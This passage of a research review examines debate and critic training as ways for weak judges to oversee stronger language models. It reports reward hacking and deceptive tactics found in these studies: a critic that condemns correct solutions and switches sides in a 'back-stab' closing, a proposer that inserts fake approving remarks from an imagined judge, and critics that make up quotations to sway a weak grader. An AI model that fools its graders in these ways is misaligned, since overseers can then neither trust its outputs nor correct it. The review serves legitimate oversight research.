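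The reward models received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage. The critics say the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

When the outside researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The model supplied with the original code chose B 88.5% of the time even before reinforcement learning.

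They then gave both the model and the grader the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering, with new instructions for the grader. With these fixes, accuracy rose to about 70% during training, compared with about 50% in the original setup, and the reward rose too. This reversed the original result in this one setting.

The repaired grader was better equipped to catch fabrication because it had the passage to check against and new instructions to distrust quotations that didn't match it.

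In one more run, the researchers shortened the passages for the model and withheld them from the grader again, but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the original model's decline must also have depended on the older model or its instructions. The researchers' narrow definition of reward hacking excludes cases where reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, even though something other than correctness must be earning the reward.

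The reanalysis has limits too. The researchers had little computing power and reran only one of the three settings. They didn't repeat the human experiments, so nobody knows how often the repaired model would have misled readers. They also didn't retrain the programming model, but they found that its training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, so that result is the stronger half of the original evidence.

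The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, since a grader without the passage was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The team added that it had never prompted or explicitly rewarded deception, and that common training software often shortens inputs. The first point is only partly convincing, because the readers in the human study had three minutes to look things up in the passage, while the grader couldn't see it at all. The outside researchers also noted that earlier studies with uninformed judges had given those judges other help, such as verified quotations or an opposing debater.

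### When only persuasion can raise the reward

The missing passages matter because training acts on differences in reward. A grader that sees only the question q and the argument a gives a score r(q, a), which doesn't depend on the passage. An argument therefore earns the same score whether the passage supports or contradicts it. Even a model that had read the passage would earn no more reward for being right, unless true arguments happened to sound better.

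If a model without the passage can only guess between two answers, each is right about half the time, so even a perfect grader would reward both equally on average. For most questions in the original QuALITY setup, the model couldn't learn which answer was true, and the grader couldn't reward it for finding out. Almost the only way left to raise the score was to argue more persuasively.

The programming model could have learned to write correct programs, since it usually had the information it needed and its grader ran the code. But a program that passed the two easiest tests got full reward even if it failed the other thirty or so.

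CriticGPT's planted bugs addressed this problem by giving the contractor who graded the critiques one bug whose location they already knew. A critique that found it could therefore score higher than one that merely sounded expert. For every other claim, the contractor still had to read the program and work out whether the critic was right.

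## A debate critic that learned to attack correct solutions

In debate, developers deliberately reward persuasion. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. Two models read a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. Developers train both models to win, and whatever one gains the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose the other's false claims.

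The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In one of the paper's examples, Alice states how many primes there are in a very large range and in each half of it. If her total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and so on until one number is left, which the judge can test. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 steps. The judge checks the additions and tests one number, and Alice can't win with a false total. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so the method needs two debaters of similar ability.

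Irving and colleagues anticipated this objection in a section headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both models for acting honestly, but they had no definition of honesty to score against, and two models with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. So they relied on the opponent, and on letting both models choose what to argue. The two may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. To detect failure, they suggested asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If every statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, debate isn't working.

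"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits in which the judge saw only six pixels of each picture. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. That rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them and the dishonest player had to name its false answer in advance. Without that rule, moving last was a large advantage, even though neither player could lie about a pixel. The honest player won 81.5% of games when it moved second but only 67.4% when it moved first.

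### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The first encouraging results with language models came from the QuALITY reading test. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

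| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive without training them, by sampling up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Verdicts became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The consultant result is weaker than it looks, because the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, whichever answer they had been given.

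In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fixed this by training the judge to be less agreeable. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate, using the judge's confidence in its side as the reward. By the end of training, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

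After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though the second figure is noisy. Nearly everything the trained consultants quoted in their second speech repeated their first. When Arnesen and colleagues brought in a different judge, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge. This is fairly good evidence that an opponent can keep an effect reward from producing empty persuasion.

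Refutation may not have been the reason. When the judge read two consultants' independently written speeches side by side, it was right 75% of the time, against 77% for debate. Debates with only one speech per side, which left no room for rebuttals, worked as well as longer ones. The judge seems to have benefited mostly from comparing the evidence for two answers, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected it to benefit from one model catching the other in a lie.

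Julian Michael, who worked on that study, listed further gaps in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Google DeepMind had tried debate on questions that involved no hidden text and found no benefit. The studies had also shown judges becoming more accurate, but the aim is to make the trained models more accurate. When asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to lie, Michael replied that developers have to rely on the other debater to point out lies and on rules that the judge enforces.

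### Arguing for what the model believes

Two studies from October 2025 seemed to strengthen the case for rewarding persuasion. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four models on moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer. They treated a model's stance as a belief if it stayed the same when they repeated and reworded the question. All four models won more debates when they defended their own stance than when they opposed it.

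That fits the idea that lying is harder, but the result could also come from the judge's own views. The judge favoured the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating it. If the judge and the debaters had similar views, a model arguing for its own view would usually have been arguing for the judge's view too. When another model compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

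Carro and colleagues also described a judge who disagreed with the models, then let the models choose which side to argue. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, so letting debaters choose a side doesn't ensure that they argue for what they believe. Speaking order mattered again. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a strong advantage in all but one pairing.

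The other study, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), compared the two goals directly. It kept the model fixed and evolved the debating instructions, discarding the worst half in each of 20 generations. One version kept instructions that won debates, while the other kept pairs of instructions that together helped the judge find the right answer. Selecting for debate wins shrank the gap between accuracy on training questions and on new ones by up to 13.94%, and accuracy on new questions was often as good or better.

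A small gap can just mean that the instructions did worse on the training questions. Some training sets had only three or five questions, so overfitting was easy. With a 32-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, selecting for truth had a slight advantage. In the example run that Reedi and colleagues chart, logical strategies led for most generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The seed instructions for the deceptive group included "You lie" and "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone.

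### Training a proposer against a critic

Unlike these studies, a 2026 study by a team of safety researchers trained a model to choose its own answer and then defend it, using the harder MATH problems. A proposer model wrote a solution, and a critic model criticised it. A judge then accepted or rejected the solution without seeing the answer key. The proposer earned reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic earned reward when the judge rejected it, whether or not the solution was correct.

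The proposer and the critic both started as Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Only the debaters were trained. In the two-turn version, the judge read the solution and one critique. In the four-turn version, the proposer could reply to the critique, and the critic then made a closing statement. Both debaters could reason privately before their first turn.

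The researchers ran eight debates on each question and compared the proposer's rewards across the eight, and did the same for the critic's. They expected the results to fall between those of two simpler methods. In the first, their version of consultancy, the proposer chose its own answer and the same judge scored it with no critic present. In the second, the reward came from an answer key, and the results should be about the best that training could achieve.

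Solutions to new problems became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate did better than consultancy and worse than the answer key, as the researchers had hoped. They repeated the runs with a judge as strong as the debaters. That judge was almost always right at the start, and the four methods gave similar results.

### What the critic learned

Meanwhile, in the four-turn version with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The same happened with the strong judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

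The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotional terms, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers called this the "back-stab" strategy.

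This is the clearest case so far of an effect reward teaching a critic to make false criticisms. CTRL's critic lost reward if an invented bug led the actor to break a working program. Here the solution didn't change after the critique, so a false criticism lowered the critic's reward only if the judge recognized it as false.

The researchers blamed the critic's incentives and the order of play. The critic always gained when the judge rejected a solution, had no separate incentive to be honest, and always spoke last. The incentive problem seems more serious, because when a solution is correct, the critic can earn a reward only if the judge makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues wanted both debaters to be free to argue for the truth, but only the proposer had that freedom here.

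The problem also grows as the proposer improves, because the critic has fewer chances to earn a reward honestly. If 80% of solutions are correct, a critic that gets only wrong solutions rejected can win at most 20% of debates. To win more, it has to get correct solutions rejected.

### How solutions improved while verdicts got worse

The proposer kept improving while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. This is possible because training compares solutions to the same problem, so the proposer can learn from a harsh judge as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

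In this invented example, 80% of solutions are again correct, and the judge becomes much harsher during training. The advantages in the last two rows are average rewards minus the overall average, because the researchers subtracted each group's mean and didn't divide by its standard deviation.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 5% |
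| Verdicts that are right | 84% | 43% |
| Advantage of a correct solution | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Advantage of a wrong solution | −0.40 | −0.20 |

Late in training, the judge is wrong more than half the time. But it is still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, so training pushes the proposer towards correct solutions, though only half as strongly. If the judge accepts correct solutions with probability A and wrong ones with probability B, the push towards correctness is proportional to A − B. It disappears if the critic gets every solution rejected, and it reverses if wrong solutions become easier to defend than correct ones.

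The critic's win rate rises from 20% to 75% of debates, mostly because it learns to mislead the judge. Of the 55-point gain, 48 points come from getting the judge to reject more correct solutions and 7 from getting it to reject more wrong ones.

The researchers pointed out that a dishonest critic may be acceptable if the developer only needs the solutions. But a developer who wanted to use the critic as a reviewer, or to rely on the judge's verdicts, would be worse off than before training. If the critic kept improving, A − B could also eventually shrink to zero, though the runs were too short to show whether it would.

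### How much one run can show

The researchers called their results "signs-of-life" and gave several reasons for caution. The charts come from a single random seed. They had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy, so the comparison may make debate look better than it is. They had also told the debaters to seek the truth, which if anything makes the critic's attacks on correct solutions more striking, but they didn't test what happened without that instruction.

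The models also had at most 768 tokens, or perhaps 500 to 600 words, for each turn, including the private reasoning. That is short for a hard competition problem, so some of the improvement in every run may have come from learning to fit a solution within the limit. The limit may also have made it easier for the critic to attack a solution than to check it.

The evidence for the rise in false criticism is more convincing than the evidence for debate's advantage over consultancy. The rise appeared with both judges, the transcripts showed how it happened, and the reward gives an obvious reason for it.

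### Possible repairs

The researchers suggested penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. But if the same weak judge decides whether the proposer has shown this, the proposer gains by calling every critique spurious. The penalty would work best for critiques that the judge can check easily, such as a claim that a sum is wrong.

They also suggested that both models write their closing statements at the same time. Irving and colleagues had proposed simultaneous moves for the same reason, and the results of Carro and colleagues suggest that it is worth preventing either model from having the last word. Simultaneous closing statements would prevent the sudden change of position at the end, or at least let the proposer prepare for it. But the critic would still have to attack correct solutions to earn a reward. The researchers weren't sure whether these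 changes would produce a sound game or only expose subtler failures.

A more direct fix is to let the critic agree with a solution. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes debates in which the critic reasons about a solution and then decides whether to support it, and both debaters can see why it chose its side. Those debates worked as well with a single critique as with further rebuttals, so removing the later turns might reduce performance only slightly.

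A developer could also leave the critic untrained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that worked with some of the same people, tested this without training any models. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. They then simulated training by selecting the solutions that did best with the judge. If the judge ranks N solutions and the proposer submits the best of n random draws, the chance of submitting the solution with rank k, counting from the worst, is

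(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the judge's favourite is submitted about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy. Letting the judge read a critique first removed that effect. But selecting the most damaging critiques, as training a critic would tend to do, did not significantly improve accuracy further.

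This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a critic at all, and that training it to win may add the risk of false criticism for little gain. But the test was small and too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from training the critic to win. Selecting from existing critiques also can't reproduce everything that training does. Arcadia Alignment note that a trick that works on the judge for every question might emerge only in reinforcement learning, and the critic's habit of condemning every solution looks like such a trick.

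Google DeepMind has also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, with a model as judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training one model with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. But Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a critic that made only true claims could mislead by choosing which ones to make and how to frame them.

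### Incentives for honesty that the models didn't learn from

Another approach is to design a game in which honesty should be the best strategy even against a clever opponent. In debate, a dishonest model can split a false claim into many parts and hide the mistake where its opponent can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate to prevent this. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check.

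Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game on QuALITY questions. They penalised the estimator using the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the estimator's probability that a claim was true and y is 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false. This penalty favours honest estimates. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for an estimate of 0.7 and 0.25 for an overconfident estimate of 0.9. The prover earned rewards for exposing bad estimates and for splitting claims in ways that led to the right final answer. Larger models checked the final claims.

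Almost nothing improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models did little better. In a published example, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage. The models that checked the final claims were also inconsistent, so the rewards were only weakly related to the truth.

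The paper's abstract says that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the measurements don't show this. Unlike the MATH critic, which learned its reward too well, the prover hardly changed from the original model during training. One reason may be that Guan and Hou updated it only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in a 100-round run.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in practice, and they don't think it refutes the design. They also say the problem isn't just scale, but that is hard to establish with small models, short debates and unreliable rewards. They didn't test arguments with a deliberately hidden mistake, so it's unknown whether the design would catch a prover that had learned to hide one.

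## Google DeepMind's test of debate with a word limit on the critic

Google DeepMind's debate training used stronger models and harder problems than the MATH experiment. The proposer's answers improved and stayed good, and the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones. Both results depended on a limit on how many words the critic could write. The critic still learned to attack correct solutions, but with the limit it seldom won that way.

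### Eight votes on every solution

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses one model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.) The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers a program can check. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that stays fixed during training. As in the MATH experiment, it reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct.

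The judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of training a weaker model is grading a stronger one. The researchers wanted this arrangement because they expect developers to use each generation of models to help train the next.

The judge votes eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes for the proposer, and the critic's is 1 − r. When six of the eight votes accept the solution, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25, whether or not the solution is correct.

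Suppose the answer is correct and all eight votes would have favored it if the critic had conceded. Conceding would have earned the critic nothing, while a baseless objection that turned two votes against the answer would have earned 0.25. Training with this reward can therefore reinforce an objection that loses the debate.

The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. As in the MATH experiment, the researchers compared debate with an answer key and with a judge that had no critic.

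### Measuring whether the judge can still tell

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the answer key. Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

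This measure is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the judge accepts wrong solutions as often as correct ones. In this invented example, the proposer writes 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions both early and late in training, but learns to make the wrong ones more convincing.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
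| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Verdicts that are right | 81% | 71% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The reward rises even though the solutions are no better. The share of correct verdicts falls only to 71%, because a judge that accepts every solution is still right about the 70 correct ones. The coefficient falls much further, so the researchers prefer it and count a fall in it as reward hacking.

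### Reaching a peak and staying there

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge who reads a critique | 74.74% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.30% | 1 |

Debate raised the peak by 2.11 points and the answer key raised it by 4.67, so debate achieved about 45% of the answer key's gain. This figure is rough, because the paper's margins of error imply that the gain from debate was between 0.7 and 3.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that these margins are too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

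The bigger difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. The proposer had learned to write comments that posed as the judge's or an imaginary critic's. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

One of these solutions was for a problem about the number of possible orders in which a secretary could type the letters left over after lunch. It gave the answer as 128, but the correct answer is 704. It also included approving remarks from a made-up critic and a made-up judge, and described the problem as an "easy win". The real judge accepted the solution. During training, the real judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

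A developer with an answer key could stop training when accuracy peaks, but could also train on the key and wouldn't need a judge. Without a key, the developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising, so choosing the version with the highest reward means choosing one that has had the most training in fooling the judge. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so stopping late did little harm, which would be valuable even if the two peaks were the same height.

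Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so each step changed the proposer less. They don't report a judge-only run at the lower rate, which would have helped show how much the slower training mattered. But it probably doesn't explain all of the stability. When they matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, neither player improved consistently after about 40% of the steps, and the proposer didn't develop the habit of impersonating the judge.

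The researchers also found that tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With the answer key, the proposer earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. With the judge, this gap was much smaller, and the contrast between the two gaps grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training data. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every problem, while solving problems takes more specific skills. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model a trick that works on many others.

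### What the critic learned

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

With a word limit, the critic relied on two strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. Over the course of training, the critic went from often conceding that a solution was correct to rarely doing so.

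Some critiques identified real errors. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise the product of two quantities that add up to 8. It found a lower bound for the first quantity and assumed that the quantity could equal the bound. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that, at the bound, a certain cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three. This was correct, and the judge rejected the solution after checking the claim.

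In another debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence and checked both of its answers. The critic claimed there was an "outcome-changing error" in how the proposer handled a special case. The proposer had already shown that this case gave no solution, and the judge rechecked it and dismissed the objection.

A critic can accurately point out a skipped step and still lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The judge is told that only the final answer matters, so a solution with a real gap in its reasoning should win if its answer is right. The researchers add that this rule makes judging harder, because a judge that finds a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the problem itself to learn whether the answer is right.

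After training, critics given two different sets of instructions attacked and nitpicked in the same way. One set told the critic that its "primary duty is to the truth" and that it should confirm correct solutions. The other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct.

In the reverse test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, and sometimes revealed it by writing things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

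The reward made a dishonest proposer honest. It could win votes by solving the problem, which the researchers think was easier than deceiving the judge. The reward also made an honest critic adversarial. When the solution was correct, as in the MATH experiment, the critic had no honest way to win votes.

The researchers accept some of this, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they compare the ideal critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt, and say the critic may lie. But the critic they got disappointed them. It used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws. They also worry that the word limit blocks substantive critiques that need more room. With 150 words, the critic was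 more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

The researchers didn't count how many of the critic's claims were true. The descriptions come from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, so they show which tactics the critic used but not how often its critiques were spurious. That rate is the most important missing number for a developer who wants to keep the critic as a reviewer.

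Besides the word limit, the harder problems may have helped. The proposer initially got about a third of them wrong, so the critic had many real errors to find. The MATH critic had fewer real errors to find, so it had fewer chances to earn a reward by pointing one out.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic routinely made up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The researchers call these "audacious bluffs", and they easily swayed the judge. The critic's valid critiques were almost all about copying errors.

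Only the judge had changed, not the critic's reward. A judge that worked through the mathematics could reject a bluff, so bluffing earned the critic less reward. This is fairly direct evidence that the same reward for moving a score can produce much more fabrication when the grader checks less.

Debate still did better than the weakened judge alone, which the proposer learned to fool very quickly. Letting the proposer reply to the critique raised accuracy further, nearly to the level the stronger judge had reached in debates without a reply. The weakened judge's coefficient fell about as fast as the stronger judge's had, but it started lower.

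In one of these debates, the critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative without alleging an error. The proposer answered that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. The proposer spoke last in these debates, whereas the critic had spoken last in the MATH experiment. But the proposer's replies also came to rely on capital letters and accusations, so part of their benefit may have come from matching the critic's rhetoric. Replies did not help with the stronger judge.

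False critiques did not always stop the proposer from improving. In one run, the researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, training did not discourage this, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in debates with normal instructions.

### Being right and convincing the judge

In the main experiments, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. To find out whether the model could do better, the researchers trained a critic alone on solutions from a fixed copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time they used the answer key and tried two rewards. The table shows what each one gives credit for, alongside the reward used in the debates.

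| Reward | When the solution is correct | When the solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge rejects it | The judge rejects it |
| Verdict | The critic supports it | The critic opposes it |
| Convincing | The judge accepts it | The judge rejects it |

With the verdict reward, the critic learned to classify new solutions as correct or wrong reasonably well, so when it attacked correct solutions in the debates, it was not necessarily because it couldn't recognise them. With the convincing reward, it improved only slowly.

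The paper shows learning curves but no final scores, and the researchers warn that the two rewards aren't directly comparable. They did not analyse the critiques in detail. They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to provide a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its judgements.

Either problem would weaken the training signal. Suppose the judge reaches the right verdict 80% of the time when the critic takes the right side and 70% of the time when it takes the wrong side. Switching to the right side raises the verdict reward from 0 to 1, but raises the convincing reward by only 0.1 on average. If the judge votes eight times, its average vote typically varies by about 0.15 from one try to the next, so the critic would need roughly 20 pairs of critiques to tell the better side from the worse one with reasonable confidence. Under the verdict reward, one pair is enough.

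The convincing reward is an effect reward tied to the truth. It improves on the reward in the debates by removing the incentive to get correct solutions rejected. But the critic still learns about the truth only through the judge's reaction. It gets no credit for a true critique that the judge ignores, and if the judge would have reached the right verdict anyway, an empty critique gets the same reward as a careful one.

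Like the verdict reward, the effect reward leaves the critic's reasons unchecked, but it also favours persuasive ones. When a solution is wrong, an invented error that convinces the judge gets a higher reward than a real one that the judge can't follow. *Critique-RL* trained its critic on verdicts first, then added an effect reward. This approach requires an answer key, so developers can't use it directly on the tasks where they most need a judge.

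The researchers see the slow learning as a limit on debate itself. Convincing a judge of the truth seems considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. A critic trained on a judge's reactions may therefore learn to exploit those blind spots first.

### Whether the critic needs training

In preliminary experiments, Google DeepMind also trained the proposer while keeping the critic fixed. The results were similar to or worse than those with no critic. The researchers concluded that training the two together is essential, though they give no figures.

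In Arcadia Alignment's simulation, by contrast, selecting the most damaging critiques added little. In a follow-up, one of the researchers separated two effects of sampling more critiques. Averaging the judge's opinion over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Favouring the most damaging ones made little difference, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply.

The two results may be compatible. In the simulation, the solutions came from a fixed pool, so the proposer couldn't learn to write solutions that an unchanging critic would miss. The proposer can learn this in reinforcement learning, where an unchanging critic, like the judge, becomes a fixed target for it to exploit. Training may matter mainly because it lets the critic adapt as the proposer finds new exploits. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a trained critic might help only after the proposer has learned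 to exploit an untrained one.

The average also combines problems with different results. On five of the ten programming problems, the most damaging critiques tended to include a counterexample (an input on which the program fails), and selecting those critiques raised accuracy. On another problem, even the selected critiques contained no working counterexample, and accuracy fell. The critics were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off to save money. They often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

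One of the published counterexamples is wrong. The program uses a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. In one small case, the network is a line of three points and the walk starts in the middle. The formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting to the other takes 4 more on average.

In the weaker critique, the critic calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case. In the stronger one, it calculated 4 and called the formula wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after reading the first critique and 0% after reading the second. Both calculations were mistaken, but selecting critiques by their effect on the judge favoured the one that disagreed with the program. That critique was right that the program was incorrect, but the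 reason it gave was false.

### When a judge gains from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that a critic is useful only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. The researchers did not train the models, and they let the critic agree with the answer. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, first without a critic and then with one.

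| Debater and judge | Change in macro F1 | Right verdicts with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Macro F1 here averages the judge's scores on correct and wrong answers. In the first three pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it.

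The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show which condition matters more. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut it from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the largest Qwen pairing.

Google DeepMind's results fit the second condition. Its standard judge checked the critic's claims and usually caught the bluffs, while the weakened judge, which couldn't check the claims, often accepted the bluffs. But a judge that checks claims early in training may later stop. The shrinking explanations in the judge-only runs suggest that a proposer can learn to write in ways that discourage checking, and a critic could presumably do the same.

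People may gain from debate in cases where models don't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and model judges on claims about ten scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, and judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the 507 human participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. They did not impose such a belief on the models in this table.

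| Judge and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, and for a group of that size, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the drop for Gemma is too large to be.

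Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to gain. Gemma, a much smaller model, may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. The researchers didn't vary the gap in ability directly and describe this explanation as tentative.

Google DeepMind's eight votes came from one model, so they average out chance but not the model's biases. When Carro and colleagues enlarged panels of model judges from three to seven, accuracy didn't improve significantly. Discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel mixed different models and personas, but slightly lowered it when every judge was a copy of the same model. A mixed panel might therefore be harder for a critic to fool, but the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study weren't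 trained against the judges, so they couldn't learn the panel's weaknesses.

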